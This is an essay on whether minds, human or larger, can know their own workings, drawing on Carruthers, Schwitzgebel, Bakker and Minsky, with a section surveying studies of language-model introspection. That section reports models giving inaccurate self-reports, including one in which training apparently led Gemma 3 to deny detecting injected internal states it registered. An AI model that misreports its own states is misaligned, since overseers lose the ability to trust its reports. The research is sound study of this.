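The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that we work out our own beliefs and decisions with the same faculty we use to work out other people's from what they say and do. In the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), he says the only difference is that we have more evidence about ourselves, such as inner speech and mental images. If a woman finds herself silently saying "I'd better ring my mother", she interprets this as a decision so quickly that she seems to observe the decision itself.

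Split-brain patients are important to Carruthers's argument. One of them, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" reached his right hemisphere. *Split-Brain*, a review of this research, says he had no insight into why. In *Interpretive Sensory-Access Theory and the Argument Against Introspection*, Peters reports Carruthers's view that, for all we know, we are like Joe and only have the impression that we observe our own intentions. The patients show that an interpretation can feel like direct knowledge, but their mistakes don't show that the rest of us are always interpreting, because they had lost a connection between the hemispheres that we still have.

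Morris and colleagues found that people describe their own choices better than observers do. Carruthers expects this, because people have evidence about themselves that observers lack. Someone choosing a home, for example, may remember thinking "too noisy" or picturing the kitchen. To refute him, researchers would need to show that people know about decisions that left no trace in words, images or feelings. Some people report thoughts without words or images, but Carruthers can say that they have interpreted themselves without realising it.

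If Carruthers is right, more working memory would help people interpret themselves, because they could keep more of their inner speech and imagery in mind as evidence. But they would still have to infer their beliefs and decisions, however much evidence they could hold. This introspective limit would apply to any mind built the same way.

### Are we wrong even about what we are experiencing now?

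Carruthers accepts that we have direct access to what we see, hear and feel. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that we can describe even these experiences accurately. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that people make large mistakes about their current experience, even when they pay attention and have no reason to deceive themselves. Many people believe, for example, that they see most of the scene in front of them clearly. They can test this by drawing a playing card without looking at it, staring straight ahead, and slowly moving the card in from one side. They usually have to bring it surprisingly close to the centre of their vision before they can tell which card it is.

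One reply is that the card shows only what people can recognise. A scene may *seem* clear all the way to the edges even if nobody could read a card there. But many people who try this say they were wrong about the experience itself, and that the edges had been hazy all along. The question is hard to settle because nobody else can inspect the experience to check which description is right.

More working memory wouldn't much help someone who makes this mistake, because they are describing a single experience as they have it. They may go wrong because whenever they wonder whether something is clear, they look straight at it, which makes it clear. So if Schwitzgebel is right about such cases, introspection has a weakness that has nothing to do with working memory capacity.

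*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review of theories of consciousness, says it is still established that people explain their actions with plausible theories rather than the actual causes, and that the same applies to their reports of current experience. That general claim is hard to reconcile with how accurately Morris and colleagues' participants described their choices. The review also describes an experiment in which researchers secretly switched people's answers to a survey about morals, and their attitudes then shifted too. If explaining an opinion can change it, introspection has the same difficulty as MacKay's brain scientist, whose description alters the brain of the person who reads it.

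### What we might know directly

Defenders of privileged access hold that we know at least some of our own mental states directly. A man with toothache doesn't need to notice that he is holding his jaw to know that he is in pain. Morris and colleagues give the example of a song playing in someone's head, which the person hears without having to infer it from their own humming.

Few of the experiments count against this view. The shoppers were wrong about why they preferred the last pair of stockings, but nobody showed that they were wrong about which pair they preferred. Choice blindness is harder to reconcile with the view, since people accepted a face they had rejected. But some of them noticed and said nothing, and others may have forgotten their choice, or changed their minds when they saw the second face again. They could have known their preference directly when they chose and lost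 track of it a few seconds later.

This kind of direct knowledge also covers much less than the asymmetry claim does. As McGinn says, the man doesn't learn from introspection how his pain depends on his brain, and more working memory would not change that.

Suppose a person had direct access to all 86 billion of their neurons. At four neurons a second, they would need about 680 years to take in the state of their brain at a single moment. They would have every fact about their neurons but be unable to put them together. The limit would then be cognitive, and a larger working memory might make a real difference. Psychologists can't test this on people, because nobody receives that much information about their own brain.

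## Would a more capable mind be opaque to itself too?

Nobody receives a full report on their own brain, and Bakker thinks that intelligent aliens wouldn't either, if they evolved as we did.

### Scraps of information

*The Last Magic Show* (Bakker, 2012) cites an estimate that the human brain performs about 38,000 trillion operations a second, and contrasts this with how little information reaches consciousness. That information includes hardly anything about the processing itself, according to a summary on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2012). Bakker calls this the Blind Brain Theory, and thinks the missing information causes some of the most puzzling features of consciousness.

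The huge number is weaker evidence than it seems. Fuel may ignite in a car's engine 6,000 times a minute, while the dashboard shows a single figure for the engine's speed. Drivers aren't misled, because the figure is accurate and they know the engine does much more than the dial shows. Bakker's more important claim is that brains give no sign that anything is missing, so people mistake the little information they get for all of it.

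A later review on Conscious Entities describes how Bakker extended the theory to aliens in *On Alien Philosophy*. He begins with Aristotle, who thought the earth stands still because the stars don't seem to shift against one another the way trees do when we walk past them. Aristotle's reasoning was good, but the stars are so far away that even the nearest shifts by less than a thousandth of a degree in a year, and he had no way of noticing that he lacked this information.

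Bakker's aliens make the same mistake about their planet and a similar one about their minds. Their senses evolved to find food, predators and mates. Because they live in groups, they have also become good at guessing what others want, using shortcuts that don't require seeing inside another alien's head. When they use these shortcuts on themselves, they get useful answers but don't know where the answers come from. The review compares this to catching a ball. Most people can't say how they do it, and anyone who wrote down a method would probably describe the wrong one, because the brain uses a quick method that isn't the best available.

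The argument depends on a mind's history, not its size. A larger mind that evolved the same way would presumably be about as blind to itself as we are. But the argument doesn't apply to a mind that engineers designed to watch itself. It also doesn't imply that the aliens would be especially good at explaining humans. An alien scientist who examined our brains with instruments would see things that we miss, but so would a human scientist with the same instruments.

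One reader of the review objected that if our minds can't analyse how we think, we can't trust Bakker's theory either. Bakker replied that we can't see what stars are with the naked eye, yet we have found out. In his words, "metacognition, like the human eye, needs help", where metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. This defends the theory well, but makes it less useful for supporting the asymmetry claim. If instruments can correct a mind's picture of itself, a larger mind could use them too.

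### Machines as confused as we are

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, made a similar prediction about machines in his 1965 paper *Matter, Mind and Models*. He says that one thing is a model of another, for a particular person, if that person can use it to answer questions about the other. A street map is a model of a town for someone who wants to find the station, but not for someone who wants to know who lives there. People also have models of themselves, and when asked what kind of thing he is, a man answers by describing his self-model.

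Minsky thinks this model divides roughly into two parts, because we need two kinds of explanation in everyday life. If we find a chair on a table, we may want to know what is holding it up, and also who put it there and why. The man's self-model likewise has a part for his body and a part for his goals and social life, so he says he has a body and a mind. When he tries to say more, he gets confused, because the two parts overlap in ways too complicated for him to describe.

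Minsky explains free will in much the same way. People can find rules behind some of their actions but not others. They dislike thinking that either rules or chance controls them, so they attribute the remaining actions to a will. But they can never say anything definite about the will, because as soon as they find a pattern in it, they move that pattern to the rule-based part of their self-model. Minsky expected intelligent machines to have self-models with similar gaps, and to be as confused and stubborn as people are about mind, matter and free will.

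A larger mind like this might well believe the asymmetry claim. Minsky remarks that someone who thoroughly understands a machine feels no urge to say it has a will. If the larger mind thoroughly understood us, it would see only rules behind our choices. When it thought about its own choices, it would find gaps and explain them by saying it has a will. It would then seem free and mysterious to itself in a way that we did not.

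Still, Minsky's prediction is about the answers a machine would give from its everyday self-model. He thought that even a complete scientific theory of the mind would barely change such models, because facts about neurons are too remote from the questions people ask in daily life. Similarly, chemists still use chemical concepts, although quantum theory underlies them. A larger mind might therefore have a correct theory of itself and still talk nonsense about its free will. Minsky saw no logical reason why a machine couldn't understand the basic principles of how it works.

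We can't test his prediction by asking today's chatbots whether they have minds. They learn from human writing, which is full of confusion on the subject, so they could repeat that confusion whatever their self-models were like.

### Keeping better records

Minsky thought that machines might eventually know themselves much better than we do. In *Losing Track*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, he points out that people are bad at keeping track of unfinished mental jobs. Few readers can easily follow "the malt that the rat that the cat that the dog worried killed ate". By the time they reach the three verbs at the end, they have forgotten which animal goes with which verb. Computer programs often handle such cases by keeping unfinished jobs in a stack and returning to them in order.

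Evolution fixed the design of our brains long before anyone wanted to understand them, but engineers can give machines better ways to keep and examine records of what they do. Minsky concludes that machines could be far more conscious than we are, though he uses "conscious" in a fairly modest sense. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he says some parts of the brain remember a little of what other parts did in the last two or three minutes, which helps a person who is stuck see what went wrong. He also warns that a machine with good records wouldn't automatically know how to use them, and that a machine that could easily change itself could easily wreck itself.

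Suppose a machine has 1,000 units, and 100 of them each monitor five others, with no overlap. They monitor 500 units, which leaves half of the machine unmonitored. A machine with 1,000,000 units in the same proportions would also leave half of itself unmonitored, but that half would be 500,000 units, or 500 times the size of the whole smaller machine. A larger mind built like this would know as large a share of itself as we do of ourselves, but would have far more left to explain.

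The designer can change the share by changing the number of monitors:

| Units | Monitors | Units watched | Units unwatched | Share unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 500 | 999,500 | 99.95% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0% |

If the monitors also watch one another, a fifth of the units can watch the whole machine. But those units could be doing other work, so evolution might well keep the number of monitors small, as it seems to have done in us.

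Even a machine that monitored all its units would have only a rough record of its own state. Five units that can each be on or off have 32 possible combined states, and a single on-off monitor can't distinguish them all. For example, it might turn on whenever at least one of the five is on, but it couldn't show which one. A full record of five units would normally take another five, as with the device that used four of its eight switches to copy the other four.

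An outline might be enough for the machine to learn how it works in general. If all its units work in the same way, it can learn about the unwatched ones from those it watches, as a pollster learns about a whole country from a sample. But this fails if the monitors all watch the same kind of process. People notice much of their inner speech but almost nothing of how they remember that 4 times 7 is 28, and noticing more inner speech wouldn't help them learn how they remember it.

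### Do language models know themselves?

Researchers can test some of these ideas on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how such programs work, points out that researchers can readily observe and alter the programs' internal states, which they can't do with a living brain.

A correct self-report alone doesn't show that a model has special access to its own workings. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that could report the setting that controls how random its writing is, but another model could infer the setting equally well from the same text. Researchers therefore compare models' self-reports with what outsiders can infer about them.

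In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared a model with a more capable outsider. They trained several models to describe which inputs, such as the names of cities, set off particular patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model. Another program scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 on its own patterns, while Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large, scored 64. A harder test, scored differently, used the small model's whole activity at one point in a text. The small model scored 50 on it and the large one scored 13.

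Similarity to the small model seems to have mattered more than size. After Li and colleagues taught the large model to translate the small model's activity into its own, the large model's scores rose to 74 and 34. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the small model, scored 77 and 49, about the same as the small model itself. So a similar internal code helps with reading a model's activity, but another model can have one too.

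The models also needed outside help to learn about themselves. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and asked it whether and how its answer would change without the hint. Before training, it was exactly right only 9% of the time. After they trained it on the results of such experiments, it was right 83% of the time. A Llama model with the same training was right about Qwen 58% of the time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly reports that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations from other models, even stronger ones.

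Other recent results point the other way. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether changing a question would change their answers. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading sentence in a simple arithmetic problem would make no difference, but it changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine out of ten attempts by GPT-5.5 and in all ten by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zeng and colleagues also trained small models to predict how often such changes would alter an answer. A Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although another pair of models showed some advantage for self-prediction.

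*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well 12 models could predict nine sets of their own behaviours, such as giving up a correct answer when a user disagrees. Even when the models could read records of their own past behaviour, the average correlation between their predictions and what they did was only 0.19. An outside model that read the same records scored 0.28. The study found no evidence that the most capable models had better self-knowledge than smaller ones, but it couldn't rule out a small improvement.

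These results may be compatible, because the researchers asked about different things. Li and colleagues often gave the explainer a piece of the model's internal activity. Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies that appear only across many situations. They suggest that a model's activity on any one occasion contains no record of these tendencies. Similarly, a shopper looking at four pairs of stockings can't see that she usually prefers the pair on the right.

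*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can notice what is happening inside them as it happens. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, identified the pattern of activity that text in capital letters produces in the company's model Claude Opus 4.1, added that pattern to the model's activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model immediately answered that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

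In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspect that models can detect only that something is unusual. They wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic, without injecting anything into its internal activity. Two models that could often detect real injections also classed many of these prompts as injections. Even when given both explanations to choose from, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The experiment couldn't use the models Lindsey studied, because only Anthropic can alter their internal activity.

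Models may also register more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment on Google's Gemma 3. When the researchers suppressed activity that makes the model refuse requests, the share of injections it detected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Training seems to have made the model deny having unusual thoughts, much as politeness may have kept some people from mentioning a swapped photograph.

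*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, reports mixed evidence that models have privileged access to their own states. The evidence on whether more capable models understand themselves better is also mixed. The most capable models Lindsey tested did best, but Zeng and colleagues found that some smaller models were better than several stronger ones at predicting whether a change would alter their answers. So far, the questions researchers ask and the model's training seem to matter at least as much as its capability.

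### Studying oneself from outside

A larger mind could study itself as neuroscientists study a worm, rather than rely on introspection. It could, for example, record its own activity and examine it later. Minsky argued that no machine can analyse every step it takes as it takes it, because the analysis would be another step that needed analysing, and the machine would never get past the first one. But he thought a machine with enough memory could examine a past state in full detail.

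Suppose the larger mind needs 1,000 seconds to analyse one second of its thinking. In a year, it would analyse less than nine hours of its thinking and produce another year of it. It would never have a complete account of its life, but it probably wouldn't need one to find out how it works, just as biologists didn't need to examine every heartbeat to learn how the heart works. It could also experiment on a simulated copy, or on itself if it kept a backup, as D'ANN did in Yarkoni's story.

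One part of the larger mind could also examine another. In the first case we invented to test Pugh's saying, a brain can understand things up to half as complex as itself. The larger mind has a complexity of 200, so it can't understand itself as a whole. But suppose its complexity can be divided into parts that add up. One half, with a complexity of 100, could examine the other half in two pieces of 50 each. The halves could then swap roles, and between them they would have explained all four pieces.

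But if the pieces interacted like the switches of the rewired lamp, the four explanations wouldn't add up to an explanation of the whole.

Minsky (2005), in *The Self*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, argues that a single complete model of oneself would be too complex to use. Someone whose car won't start may think first about stuck mechanical parts, then the electrics, then the fuel. Minsky thinks people understand themselves in the same way, by switching between several partial models. A larger mind that did this might never see at a glance how its whole brain worked. But it could still understand itself in the sense that a mechanic who can find and explain any fault in a car understands the car.

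The larger mind could also ask colleagues of its own kind for help. Minsky writes that people often have better models of their friends than their friends have of themselves. He gives no evidence for this, and Morris and colleagues found that people knew more about their own choices than observers did. Colleagues who only talked to the larger mind and watched its behaviour might do no better than Bakker's aliens, who use the same shortcuts on one another as on themselves. The colleagues would be much more useful if they could examine its brain.

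A colleague, like MacKay's super-scientist, could also hold a description of the larger mind's brain without changing that brain. The larger mind could later read the description as an account of its brain's state before it started reading.

### An equal with full data

To find out why the larger mind is a mystery to itself, we could ask whether another mind with the same capacity, but with full data, could explain it. This second mind would have a complete record of the larger mind's brain and could test what would happen if any part were different.

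If an observer with the same capacity as the larger mind could explain it when given full data, the larger mind must have lacked only the data, so its self-opacity would be introspective. If no such observer could explain it even with full data, its self-opacity would be cognitive. The observer has to be an equal because a still larger mind might succeed through its extra capacity alone, which wouldn't show whether the original mind could have understood the same data.

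One success would settle the question, but a failure might not, because an equally capable mind might not have found the right theory yet. Physicians could examine hearts for centuries before William Harvey showed in 1628 that they pump blood around the body in a circuit, and that discovery didn't require a bigger brain.

Humans are roughly one another's equals, so neuroscience is already a version of this test, but nobody has full data about a human brain. Researchers can get much closer to that with language models. In Li and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3-8B, a small version of the test, a near-equal model explained patterns of activity about as well as the model that produced them did. But these patterns were separate pieces of activity, and describing them falls far short of explaining how a model produces a whole answer.

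Hayek thought an explainer had to be more complex than what it explains, so his argument implies that a mind equal to the larger one could explain the principle on which the larger mind works, but not the detail. If the equal mind ever explained the detail without relying on a machine's output, Hayek would be wrong. On his view, the larger mind's ignorance of its own details comes from a cognitive limit, so it would remain however well the mind or its colleagues could observe its brain.

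McGinn's argument also predicts that an equal that formed concepts the way we do would fail, but only at explaining consciousness. We could tell the two kinds of failure apart by giving the same data to a still larger mind of the same kind. Hayek's argument predicts that this mind would succeed if it were complex enough, while McGinn's predicts that it would fail too, because it still couldn't form the concept it needed.
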